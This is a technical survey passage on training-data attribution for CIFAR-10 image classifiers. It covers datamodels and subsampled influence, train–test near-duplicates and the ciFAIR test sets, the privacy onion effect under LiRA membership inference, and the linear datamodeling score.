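Datamodels use the same kind of data as Feldman and Zhang's subsampled influence, but estimate all the weights together by regression instead of taking a separate difference of averages for each training image.

In the toy case, the two methods give the cat different scores. Networks trained on the cat have an average margin of 0, and those trained without it have an average of 1, so the difference of averages gives the cat an influence of −1. The cat has no effect on the margin, but its score is negative because a training set with the cat has room for only one other image and is therefore less likely to include the ship. The regression accounts for the ship and gives the cat a weight of zero.

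This error nearly disappears with 50,000 images. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for half-size subsets and an unlimited number of networks, a regression without a penalty matches the difference of averages up to a constant factor. With a limited number of networks, a similar error returns by chance. Slightly more than half of the networks trained on a certain cat image may also have trained on an important ship image, so the cat's estimated effect includes some of the ship's.

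They measured how much each change improves the predictions on new subsets. The last column is the chance that a network classifying the target correctly has a higher predicted value than one misclassifying it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Networks | Output | Rank correlation | Chance of correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | right or wrong | 0.028 | 0.529 |
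| Difference of averages | 100,000 | right or wrong | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| Regression with penalty | 100,000 | margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

Recording margins produced the largest gain, and the regression produced a smaller one. The table is a little unfair to Feldman and Zhang, who wanted to find the few strongest pairs and never tried to predict the result of training on an arbitrary subset. Adding up tens of thousands of noisy influence estimates predicts that result poorly, even if the largest estimates are reliable.

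### The effect of subset size

A datamodel depends on the size of the subsets behind it. The calculation for duplicates in Feldman and Zhang's subsets applies here too. If the output on the target is 1 when the network saw at least one of $k$ interchangeable training images and 0 otherwise, each of them has a weight of about

$$\theta_i\approx(1-\alpha)^{k-1}.$$

For a group of ten, the weight is 0.39 with 10% subsets, 0.002 with 50% subsets and almost zero with 75% subsets. For a group of two, the corresponding weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Small subsets can therefore reveal a dependence on a large group. In large subsets, some member of the group is nearly always present, so the dependence is hidden.

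Ilyas and colleagues expected this pattern and checked it in a simulation that used a linear model in place of a neural network. Small subsets better predicted the effect of removing common kinds of example, and large subsets did better for rare kinds. On CIFAR-10, datamodels estimated from 10% and 50% subsets of the training set sometimes identified different training images for the same target. In one case, only the 10% datamodel identified a set of near-duplicates.

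Networks trained on subsets of 5,000 images are only 71.6% accurate, and they may depend on images that would not matter to a network trained on all 50,000. When an atypical target relies on two or three training images, a small subset usually contains none of them, so the regression has trouble identifying them. No single subset size is right for every target, and there is no theory yet for choosing one.

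### The cost, and a cheaper ranking

*DsDm* (2024), which uses datamodels to choose training data, points out that the regression finds the best possible linear datamodel if given enough networks. Most of the computation goes into training those networks. With Jordan's fast recipe, one GPU could train 300,000 networks on half of CIFAR-10 in under six days, if a half-size run takes half as long as a full one. Most groups still lack the compute to do this for larger datasets.

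In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) repeated the removal and mislabelling searches on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, using datamodels fitted to 300,000, 50,000 and 10,000 networks. With 10,000 networks, or one for every five unknown weights, removing up to 1,280 training images flipped the classification of only 31% of the test images.

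Their own method used a single network, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels to recognise different versions of the same picture. For each target, they ranked the training images of its class by feature similarity to the target. Removing up to 1,280 images from this ranking flipped the predictions for 55% of the targets. The datamodels from 300,000 networks were still better for removal, but the two methods were almost equal for mislabelling. Changing fewer than 30 labels flipped 47% of the targets with the similarity ranking and 50% with the datamodels.

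This suggests that the images at the top of a datamodel are mostly those from the target's class that look most like it. Ilyas and colleagues had found that similarity was a poor guide, but they took their features from a network trained to classify, and Singla and colleagues confirm that such features work worse. A similarity ranking still cannot replace a datamodel, because it gives an order in which to remove images but no estimate of the resulting margin.

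### Why a linear formula works

Training a network takes hundreds of steps, each dependent on the ones before, so it is not obvious why the result should be a sum of separate contributions from the training images. Ilyas and colleagues left this question open.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) splits the margin on a target image into a constant, a part that comes from individual training images, and a part from combinations of two or more. Let $B_0$, $B_1$ and $B_{\ge2}$ be the average squared sizes of the three parts, and $B$ their total. A linear datamodel can represent the first two parts, so $B_{\ge2}$ is the error that remains however many networks one trains.

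They estimate this error without fitting a datamodel, by training networks on pairs of overlapping subsets. Let $\rho$ measure the overlap, from 0 for two independent draws to 1 for identical subsets, and let $h(\rho)$ be the average product of the two margins. Then

$$\frac{B_{\ge2}}{B}\le\frac{1-h(\rho)/h(1)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

If two networks with very different training sets give nearly the same margin, combinations of training images can have only a small effect on it. Saunshi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using half-size subsets of a pool of 10,000 training images and ten seeds per subset. They estimated that combinations accounted for less than 10% of the total for almost half of the test images. The fit was worst for images with an average margin near zero.

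This measure makes the fit look better than it is, because the total $B$ includes the constant. If an image's margin averages 8 and varies between subsets with a standard deviation of 1, the constant contributes 64 and the variation 1. Combinations could then cause all of the variation and still account for less than 2% of the total. This also helps to explain the poor fit near zero, where the constant is small. The result therefore shows that many margins vary little between subsets, relative to their size. The removal experiment is better evidence that the changes themselves are additive, because Ilyas and colleagues compared predicted and true changes directly.

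Saunshi and colleagues' other argument is about which output to predict. Suppose a target has 20 related training images, and each adds 0.5 to a margin that would be −3 without them. With all 20 the margin is 7, which for two classes means a 99.9% probability of the correct label. Removing one image lowers the probability by only 0.06 points, and 14 times that is less than one point. But removing 14 images brings the margin to 0 and the probability to 50%. Probabilities level off near 100%, so the effects of removing single images are a poor guide to the effect of removing a group, whereas the margin keeps falling by 0.5 per image. The example assumes that the images' effects on the margin add up, so it can't explain why they do, but it does show why a linear formula is much more likely to work for margins than for probabilities.

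A linear datamodel adds up the separate effects of training examples, which is a poor assumption when examples are redundant or only useful in combination. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum with a more flexible formula that can represent such cases using relatively few parameters. On a reasoning task with 24 groups of training examples, some interchangeable and some useful only together, the linear datamodel's normalised error after 1,024 training runs was 0.669, compared with 0.071 for the best new version. The gain was small for a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles, a task with no such built-in structure. They did not test images, and they measured the influence of groups of examples, which were far fewer than the 50,000 separate training images in CIFAR-10.

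On CIFAR-10, the linear formula is most likely to fail for near-duplicate training images. Suppose two copies are interchangeable, and the network gets the target right if it trains on at least one of them. A linear datamodel fitted on half-size subsets gives each copy a weight of 0.5. It correctly predicts that removing both lowers the output by 1, but it also predicts that removing one lowers the output by 0.5, when the output would not actually change.

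## Near-duplicates between training and test images

A test image measures generalisation only if the network has not trained on an almost identical image. Suppose the CIFAR-10 training set contains a photograph of a frog and the test set contains a slightly brighter copy. A network that memorised the training photograph's label will probably label the copy correctly too. This raises its test accuracy without making it better at recognising new frogs.

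CIFAR-10 contains near-duplicates because its source, 80 Million Tiny Images, was collected from the web, which often has several versions of one picture. The makers of that dataset typed about 75,000 keywords into several search engines and saved the results. Krizhevsky and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing pixels, but this method easily misses shifted, stretched or recoloured copies.

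### Finding the copies

Barz and Denzler looked for copies with a network's features instead of pixels:

1. They trained a small convolutional network on the training images, using altered versions of each image, so that its features would change little when someone shifts or recolours a picture.
2. They computed the network's features for every training and test image and scaled each list of features to the same length.
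3. For each test image, they found the training image with the closest features.
4. One person looked through these pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

A simple cut-off on distance would have let in many false matches, which is why a person checked the pairs. The annotator saw both images and a map of their pixel differences, and chose one of four categories:

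- **Exact duplicate:** almost all pixels are approximately identical.
- **Near-duplicate:** both images come from the same camera shot, but with different processing, such as a colour shift or a change of scale.
- **Very similar:** the contents differ, but a viewer notices only at a second glance.
- **Different:** everything else.

The first three categories count as duplicates, and most of the pairs were near-duplicates. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images matched a training image and 39 were duplicates within the test set, compared with 891 and 104 in CIFAR-100. The usual figures of 3.3% and 10% add these two counts together, so the share of test images with a copy in the training set is 2.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.9% for CIFAR-100. Barz and Denzler suggest that CIFAR-100 has more duplicates because it is harder to find 500 different pictures of maple trees than 5,000 of birds. CIFAR-100 also has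 exact duplicates while CIFAR-10 has none, so the makers of CIFAR-100 may have skipped the basic step of removing them.

### The ciFAIR test sets

Barz and Denzler then created ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100 by replacing the duplicated test images with new pictures from Tiny Images, after comparing each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data. The training sets are unchanged, so a smaller training set cannot explain a change in accuracy. Researchers who remove duplicates from a whole dataset before splitting it need to control for training-set size. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studies images made from malware files, included this control and traced the drop in accuracy to test images with copies in the training set.

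They trained six kinds of network and measured the error rate of each on the old and new test sets:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
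| PyramidNet-272-200 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The networks kept the same ranking on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, only WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places. Their error rates had differed by 0.01 percentage points, or one test image, which is far less than the usual difference between two runs with different seeds.

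The stable ranking suggests that newer networks did not outperform older ones by memorising near-duplicates better. But all six networks are large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network that generalised equally well but could not memorise the near-duplicates would have looked worse than it was, and Barz and Denzler suspect that this may have kept some efficient designs from being published.

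### How much accuracy the copies add

The effect of the copies on measured accuracy follows from a weighted average. Let $d$ be the share of test images with a copy in the training set, $A_d$ the accuracy on those images and $A_0$ the accuracy on the rest. Then

$$A=(1-d)A_0+d\,A_d,\qquad A-A_0=d\,(A_d-A_0).$$

ResNet-110 labelled all the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its 526 errors were all among the other 9,714 images, an error rate of 5.4% on those images, so the duplicates raised its measured accuracy by about 0.16 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it mislabelled 2.9% of the duplicated images and about 28.3% of the rest, so the duplicates raised its measured accuracy by about 2.3 points.

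These numbers are smaller than the rises in the table, especially for CIFAR-10, where ResNet-110's error rate rose by 0.51 points. The rest of the rise must come from the replacement images. ResNet-110 made about 51 more errors on ciFAIR-10, so it got about 16% of the roughly 325 new images wrong, three times its error rate on ordinary test images. Harder replacement images seem to account for about two thirds of the rise on CIFAR-10, whereas removing the copies accounts for most of the rise on CIFAR-100.

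In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) had run into the same difficulty. They collected about 2,000 new test images from Tiny Images, matching the mix of keywords in CIFAR-10. ResNet-110's accuracy fell from 93.5% on the original test images to 85.2% on the new ones. Its error rate on the new images, 14.8%, was close to the 16% on the ciFAIR replacements. They attribute the drop to a small shift in the kind of picture, but could not identify the shift. Dropping the duplicated test images is probably a better way to measure the effect of copies alone than replacing them.

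Even the estimate of 0.16 points may be too high for these 286 images. Pictures that circulate in several versions, such as a car photographed for an advertisement, might be easy enough for a network to label correctly without having trained on a copy. Retraining without the matching training images would settle this, but Barz and Denzler did not do it.

Recht and colleagues used a fairly strict definition of a copy. They inspected each test image's ten nearest neighbours in the training set by two measures of pixel similarity and counted a pair if both images showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for changes in zoom, colour, stretch and position. About 800 test images, or 8% of the test set, had such a copy, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these images right. The follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reports that the copies raised accuracy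 by only 0.6 points, so they explain little of the drop of about eight points on the new test set.

### Copies found with datamodels

Datamodels can also be used to find near-duplicates, because a training image that is a copy of a test image should have one of the largest weights in that test image's datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues showed each CIFAR-10 test image to nine crowd workers, next to ten training images with extreme weights, and asked which ones pictured exactly the same object. For about 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers marked the same training image as a match. Nearly all the matching training images had one of the five largest positive weights.

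This is more than three times the share that Barz and Denzler found, but much of the difference comes from the definition, because the workers were told to include the same object in another pose, such as one car photographed from two angles. Ilyas and colleagues note that the definitions differ, but do not report how many of their matches are missing from the ciFAIR list.

CIFAR-10 has no record of where its pictures came from, so *Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* tests datamodels' ability to detect leakage on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite photographs with geographic coordinates. The paper counts a test image as leaked if its location is within a chosen distance of a training image's location, and as detected if that training image has one of the ten largest datamodel weights for the test image. Datamodels consistently detected more of the leaked images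 than a nearest-neighbour search in a network's features, the kind of search Barz and Denzler used. This is good evidence for the method. The estimate of 10% leakage in CIFAR-10 is less certain, because two different red cars can easily look like the same car at 32 by 32 pixels.

The definition matters less for accuracy than these shares suggest. The last column assumes a classifier with a measured accuracy of 93% that labels every copy correctly:

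| What counts as a copy | Share of CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy added by copies |
|---|---|---|
| Same shot, or a difference visible only at a second glance | 2.9% | 0.2 points |
| Same object in the same pose | about 8% | 0.6 points |
| Same object in any pose, according to most workers | about 10% | 0.8 points |

### Copies and the count of influential pairs

Near-duplicates matter especially in studies of influence, because their aim is to find the few training images that change a model's prediction on a test image. Feldman and Zhang found that the training and test images with the strongest influence between them were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

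Near-duplicates are a serious concern for Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment. Copies of test images in the training set add an estimated 2.3 points or so to ResNet-110's accuracy, close to the 2.54-point drop that Feldman and Zhang found when they removed the training images in their 1,015 influential pairs. If the two effects were the same, the experiment would provide little evidence about the long tail.

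The 888 affected test images cannot all be among the 891 with copies on Barz and Denzler's list, because the error counts differ too much. Before the removal, accuracy on the affected images was 72.14%, or about 247 errors, while ResNet-110 made only about 26 errors on all 891 duplicated images. Unless the two networks handle copies very differently, at least 220 or so of the affected images have no copy on the list. The true number is probably much higher, since most of the pairs are weaker and do not usually look like copies. Copies could still account for a substantial part of the 2.54 points.

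Feldman and Zhang published their CIFAR-100 estimates, and Barz and Denzler published their list of duplicates, so anyone could drop the duplicated test images and recount the remaining pairs without training a network. Measuring the loss in accuracy on the remaining images would require repeating the removal experiment, with 100 runs for each of the two training sets.

The same precaution would be necessary on CIFAR-10, even though copies change the answer on only about 15 of its test images. The number of genuine pairs should also be small, so a few copies could make up a large share of the list.

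Influence on correctness is also a poor way to find copies of test images in the training set. If networks correctly label a test image of a plane against a clear sky with or without its training copy, the copy's influence is zero. Datamodels can still detect the copy because they predict the margin, which can change even when the label doesn't.

### Copies inside the training set

Copies within the training set have the opposite effect, because they hide each other's influence.

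Barz and Denzler did not search for duplicates within the training set, but their results allow a rough estimate. CIFAR-10's test images were selected at random from each class, so a training image should be about as likely as a test image to have a copy among the training images. At the 2.9% rate for test images, about 1,400 training images would have one. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) used a looser automatic criterion and removed 5,275 images as duplicates, more than a tenth of the training set.

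Carlini and colleagues measured how much near-duplicates in the training set can protect an image from membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a network's output whether the image was in its training set. The attacker's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 100 points for perfect guessing. For the five images that became most vulnerable after de-duplication, removing one or two copies of each raised the advantage by 42 points on average. These are the most extreme cases, so they show how large the effect can be, not how common it is.

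Meeus and colleagues deliberately put near-duplicates in the training data of language models. They included five versions of each of 100 text records, nearly all differing by a single word or part of a word, and trained 1,000 models on random halves of the data. The average influence of a record on itself was 0.495, compared with 1.410 for records without copies. By the calculation for duplicates in random subsets, five fully interchangeable versions would have reduced the influence by a factor of 16, but it fell by a factor of about three, so each extra version still lowered the loss.

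Their remedy is to compare an image's largest influence with its second largest. For text records, the largest was on average 9.1 times the second when the record had no copies, but only 1.3 times when it did. On CIFAR-10, they took the training images with above-average influence on themselves and looked at those with the smallest ratios. The smallest ratio belonged to the look-alike pair with almost equal influences, and the five other cases they checked were also near-duplicates. The networks trained to estimate influence already provide these numbers, so the method needs no search for similar pictures.

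Copies between the training and test sets can make a count of influential pairs on CIFAR-10 too high, and copies within the training set can make it too low. ciFAIR-10 corrects only the first error, because it keeps the original training images. Removing the training copies as well would change the memorisation scores, because images that had a copy would no longer have one.

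## Removing the most memorised images exposes new ones

Removing a near-duplicate from the CIFAR-10 training set can raise the memorisation score of the copy that stays. Carlini and colleagues showed that removing images can also make networks memorise others that have no near-duplicates. They removed the 5,000 training images that networks had memorised most and trained new networks on the other 45,000. The new networks memorised many images that had looked safe. The researchers called this the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorised images exposes the next.

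They measured how strongly networks had memorised each image by how often membership inference succeeded on it.

### Guessing whether an image was in the training set

The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the training set if its loss is below some cut-off, because training lowers the loss on training images. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy that had trained on half of the images. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Easy images, such as a plane against a clear sky, have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them.

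Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), judges each image against its own history:

1. The attacker trains many networks, each on a random half of the data, so that about half of them have trained on any given image.
2. For each image, the attacker fits one normal curve to the outputs of the networks that trained on it and another to the outputs of those that did not.
3. The attacker runs the target network on the image and checks which curve fits its output better.

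The comparison is a ratio of two probability densities:

$$\Lambda=\frac{p\left(z\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2\right)}{p\left(z\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2\right)},$$

where $z$ is the target network's output, a quantity close to the margin, and the other symbols are the means and variances of the two curves. Suppose networks that trained on the overhead ship have a margin of about 6 on it, with a standard deviation of 1, and the others have a margin of about −1, with a standard deviation of 2. If the target network's margin is 5, the ratio is about 110, so the ship was almost certainly in its training set. For an ordinary ship the two means might be 9.2 and 9.0. A margin of 9.1 then fits both curves equally well, and the attacker learns nothing.

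Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of the images with certainty and guesses at random on the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time on every image, but only the first reveals anything definite about anyone's data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore fix a very low false-positive rate (the share of images outside the training set that the attacker wrongly flags) and report the true-positive rate (the share of training images that the attacker correctly flags). At a false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, LiRA flagged 8.4% of the training images and the loss attack flagged almost none.

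### Why the attack tracks memorisation

A short calculation connects the attack to the memorisation score. Suppose the attacker sees only whether the network labels an image correctly, and guesses "in the training set" if it does. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the probability of a correct label for networks that trained on the image and $P_{\text{out}}$ the same probability for those that did not. With equal numbers of both, the attacker's success rate is

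$$\tfrac12P_{\text{in}}+\tfrac12\left(1-P_{\text{out}}\right)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(P_{\text{in}}-P_{\text{out}}\right).$$

The last bracket is the subsampled memorisation score. The attacker's advantage, which is twice the success rate minus one, therefore equals this score.

An attacker who sees the margin has more information and can do at least as well. If training on an image raises its margin from 5 to 9, networks label it correctly either way and its memorisation score is zero, but the attack nearly always succeeds. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) also calls the memorisation score the coarser of the two measures. The difference is large on CIFAR-10. The network with 92% test accuracy had a gap of 8 points between training and test accuracy, which implies an average memorisation score of about 0.08. LiRA's average success rate on such networks was 63.8%, an advantage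 of 0.28. A high attack success rate on an image therefore shows that training on it changed the network's output, but the change may be only in confidence and not in the predicted label.

There is less direct evidence that the two measures rank images alike. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers mostly assume the link. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) tested it and found a high correlation between LiRA and a measure that compares models trained with and without an example. Carlini and colleagues looked at CIFAR-10 images and found that the easiest to attack were mostly atypical and sometimes mislabelled, much like those with high memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's study.

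### Removing the 5,000 most exposed images

Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 CIFAR-10 networks, each on a random subset that included any given image with probability one half. Training took 16 seconds per network on a GPU, about 1,000 GPU-hours in total. They ran the LiRA attack on every network and recorded how often it correctly identified whether each image had been in the training set. They then removed the 5,000 images with the highest success rates, trained new networks in the same way on the remaining 45,000, and ran the attack again. The new networks were at most two percentage points less accurate than the originals.

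At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the results were:

| Data the networks trained on | Images under attack | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves of all 50,000 images | All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| Random halves of all 50,000 images | The 45,000 least exposed | 0.1% |
| Random halves of the 45,000 least exposed | The same 45,000 | 0.6% |

The middle row shows the expected result if removing the 5,000 images had no effect on the others. In that case, exposure would have fallen by a factor of 15, but it fell by a factor of 2.5.

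An attacker could originally identify about 375 of the 25,000 images used to train a network, with two or three false alarms. All but about 20 were among the 5,000 most exposed images. After those 5,000 were removed, an attacker should have been able to identify about 20 images from a network trained on 22,500, but could identify about 135. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where they had expected a fivefold drop.

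The last two rows are not perfectly matched, because the attacker's cut-off for the 0.1% came from all 50,000 images, while the cut-off for the 0.6% presumably came from the remaining 45,000. This could account for part of the difference, but it can't explain the rises in attack success that Carlini and colleagues also measured for individual images.

### Explanations that did not hold up

Noisy scores alone could produce an onion effect. Some truly exposed images would miss the top 5,000 by chance, stay in the training set, and appear in the second round. Carlini and colleagues therefore scored every image separately with each half of their 200,000 networks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.9998, and 4,974 of the top 5,000 images were the same. This precision depends on the number of networks. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic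 Assumptions*, used 256 networks per run, and the sets of images flagged at the strictest false-positive rates changed a great deal between runs, though rankings were steadier.

Training on 10% fewer images was not enough to cause the new exposure. Carlini and colleagues removed 5,000 random images in one experiment and the 5,000 least exposed images in another, and in both cases the attack worked about as well as on the full dataset.

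The third possible explanation was that a network can memorise only a limited number of images, so removing 5,000 memorised ones made room for others. Carlini and colleagues tested this by adding 5,000 CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. If limited capacity were the explanation, the remaining CIFAR-10 images should have become less exposed, but they stayed as exposed as they had been without the additions.

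The onion effect remained when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment on their de-duplicated version of CIFAR-10, which is evidence against the last possible explanation, that near-duplicates hide one another.

### Inliers that become outliers

They favour the explanation that an image is unusual only by comparison with the rest of the training set, so once the most extreme images are gone, others become the most extreme. They compare this to a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier whose boundary between two classes depends only on the training examples closest to it. Removing those examples and retraining moves the boundary, and other examples become the closest.

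Near-duplicates do not produce such layers, because two interchangeable images are equally exposed and would be removed together. Layers form only when one image helps a network label another more than the other helps with it. For example, training on a photograph of a ship from directly overhead may be enough for a network to label one taken from a steep angle, but not the reverse. The overhead photograph then looks memorised and the steep one looks safe, but removing the overhead photograph exposes the steep one.

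To look for such pairs, Carlini and colleagues calculated how the absence of each training image affects the attack on a target image. For a target $x'$ and another training image $x$, the score is the attack's success rate on $x'$ among only those networks that did not train on $x$. The networks from the main experiment already provide this for every pair. For each target they removed the 25 images with the highest scores and measured the attacker's advantage again:

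| Ten target images | Advantage before | Advantage after removing 25 images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in the main experiment, without duplicates | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Chosen at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Initially safe (advantage below 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.14 |

For the first group, removing all 5,000 exposed images had raised the advantage to 0.80, so removing 25 well-chosen images accounted for more than half of that rise. For one target, removing 10 images raised the attack's success rate from 66% to 81%. Each newly exposed image seems to have been protected by a small number of similar ones. This also explains why the CIFAR-100 images protected none of the CIFAR-10 images, since they look too different from them.

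This is good evidence that a few neighbours can hide an image, but weaker evidence for distinct layers. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the effect is mostly limited to a second layer of outliers, because random images rose by only 0.08. Yet the initially safe images rose by 0.12, and one of them by 0.20. With ten images per group, the order of the random and safe groups may be chance, but the safest images were clearly affected too.

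### Lists that go out of date

An image's memorisation score is defined relative to the rest of the training set, so changing that set can change the score. The onion effect shows that removing a tenth of the data can change scores substantially. A list of memorised images is therefore valid only for the dataset used to measure the scores.

Carlini and colleagues also removed the images gradually. They removed the 100 most exposed images, trained new networks, measured the exposure of the remaining images, and repeated this 50 times. The 45,000 images left were about as exposed as those left after removing 5,000 at once. The gradual method removed just over 80% of the images on the original list, so updating the list after every 100 removals changed up to about 1,000 of its 5,000 entries. Measuring twice on the same data had changed only 26.

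Privacy audits use membership inference to check whether a model reveals its training data. An image that passes an audit can fail a later one because other people withdrew their images. An attacker could request the removal of particular images to expose a chosen target. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) draws the same conclusion for tests of whether a trained model counts as anonymous under European data-protection guidelines.

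Adding data is not an easy remedy either. Copies of an image make each other harder to detect when they enter the training set independently, but someone who duplicates an image to protect it adds both copies together. The attacker then has to distinguish between no copies and two, which is easier than distinguishing between none and one.

### Replications and related results

Two earlier papers had suggested this effect. *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (2017) found that removing the riskiest record lowered the highest risk in a dataset from 3.09 to 0.65 on the paper's own scale, but warned that removing the next one might not help. *SHAPr* (2021) reported that removing high-risk records does not necessarily reduce the risk for the rest.

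Hassanpour, Zarei and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Generalization Techniques*, removed three layers of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, retraining after each and leaving 35,000. Accuracy fell, and the attack's AUC stayed the same or fell slightly. The AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random training image higher than a random image from outside the training set. The results were medians of five runs, and the pattern was the same in networks with and without differential privacy.

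The flat AUC is weak evidence for the onion effect, which is how they interpret it. The AUC is an average over all images, so it barely reflects the few that are most exposed. Their attack also learned one rule for all images instead of comparing each image with its own history, so some of the highest-scoring images may just have been easy. They also did not remove random images for comparison. Removing the 15,000 supposedly exposed images did lower accuracy, with little or no gain in privacy.

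Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, studied how deleting some of a model's training data and retraining affects the remaining data. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an existing attack recognised about 80% of the remaining images as training images before the deletion and 91% or 93% afterwards (the paper gives both figures). They had not picked the deleted images for their exposure, so the increase looks more like an effect of shrinking the dataset, which Carlini and colleagues had ruled out for their own networks. The percentages also count only training images, so an attack that answered "training image" more often would score higher without being better at telling training images from other images.

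Retraining takes a lot of computation, so many researchers instead adjust the existing network to behave as if it had never seen the deleted data. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that several of these methods made many of the remaining CIFAR-10 images easier to identify as training data. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) found the same effect for some images even in networks trained with differential privacy. Both papers connect their results to the onion effect. A simpler cause is that many of the methods train further on the remaining images, which makes the network fit them more closely.

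The clearest replication is in language models. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on text containing email addresses that each appeared once. They prompted the model 25,000 times, removed the addresses it produced from the data and trained again. The new model produced addresses that the first had not, and new ones stopped appearing only after four rounds. Five models retrained on the unchanged data produced fewer distinct addresses, so the randomness of training does not explain the result. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, which suggests that they had been close to memorised from the start.

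Removing a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike random removal on CIFAR-10. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024), also on language models, found that some safe examples became exposed after the most exposed ones were removed, but that random removal caused no significant change. These studies measured exposure in different ways, so it isn't clear whether random removal matters for language models.

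How much an image is exposed also depends on how the network trains. Jebreel and Sánchez trained CIFAR-10 networks with stronger regularisation, including more altered versions of each image, dropout and a larger weight decay. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, while test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet reduced the true-positive rate to 0.5%. They did not remove any images, so the size of the onion effect in such networks is unknown.

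## Estimating influence without retraining thousands of models

Carlini et al. and Ilyas et al. trained hundreds of thousands of CIFAR-10 networks for their measurements, which few laboratories can afford to do with a larger network or dataset. Methods that need less computation start from one or a few trained networks and use gradients to estimate how an output would change if the training set changed. Some use only the finished network. Others follow the training run step by step, and the most exact of these predicts the result of retraining far better than the rest.

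### How researchers score these methods

Researchers often judged an influence method by looking at the training images it ranked highest. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, object that this is subjective and that two images can look alike without one having much effect on the other. They proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether a method can predict the results of retraining. For one test image, the procedure is:

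1. The method gives each training image a score for its effect on the test image.
2. The researcher draws $m$ random subsets of the training set, all the same size.
3. For each subset, the researcher adds up the scores of its images. The sum is the predicted output.
4. The researcher trains a network on each subset and records its actual output on the test image, such as the margin or the loss.
5. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the $m$ subsets.

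A method's overall LDS is the average over many test images.

Suppose there are four training images and the test image is a ship. A method gives the overhead ship a score of 4, a sailing boat 1, a cat 0 and an aeroplane −2. Five subsets of two images might give:

| Subset | Predicted output | Actual margin | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overhead ship, sailing boat | 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
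| overhead ship, cat | 4 | 3.8 | 2 | 1 |
| overhead ship, aeroplane | 2 | 0.9 | 3 | 4 |
| sailing boat, cat | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 3 |
| sailing boat, aeroplane | −1 | −1.5 | 5 | 5 |

With $d_j$ as the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$,

$$\mathrm{LDS}=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\cdot4}{5\cdot24}=0.8.$$

A perfect ordering gives an LDS of 1, and random scores give about 0. Only the order matters, so multiplying all of a method's scores by 100 doesn't change its LDS.

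Some researchers add up the scores of the removed images instead and predict the change in output. This gives the same ranking, because the scores of the kept and removed images always add up to the same total. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) also proves that, for random subsets, the Pearson correlation between two methods' predictions equals the correlation between their full lists of scores. The LDS therefore depends on all 50,000 scores, and a method that finds the few most influential images can still get a low LDS if its other scores are wrong.

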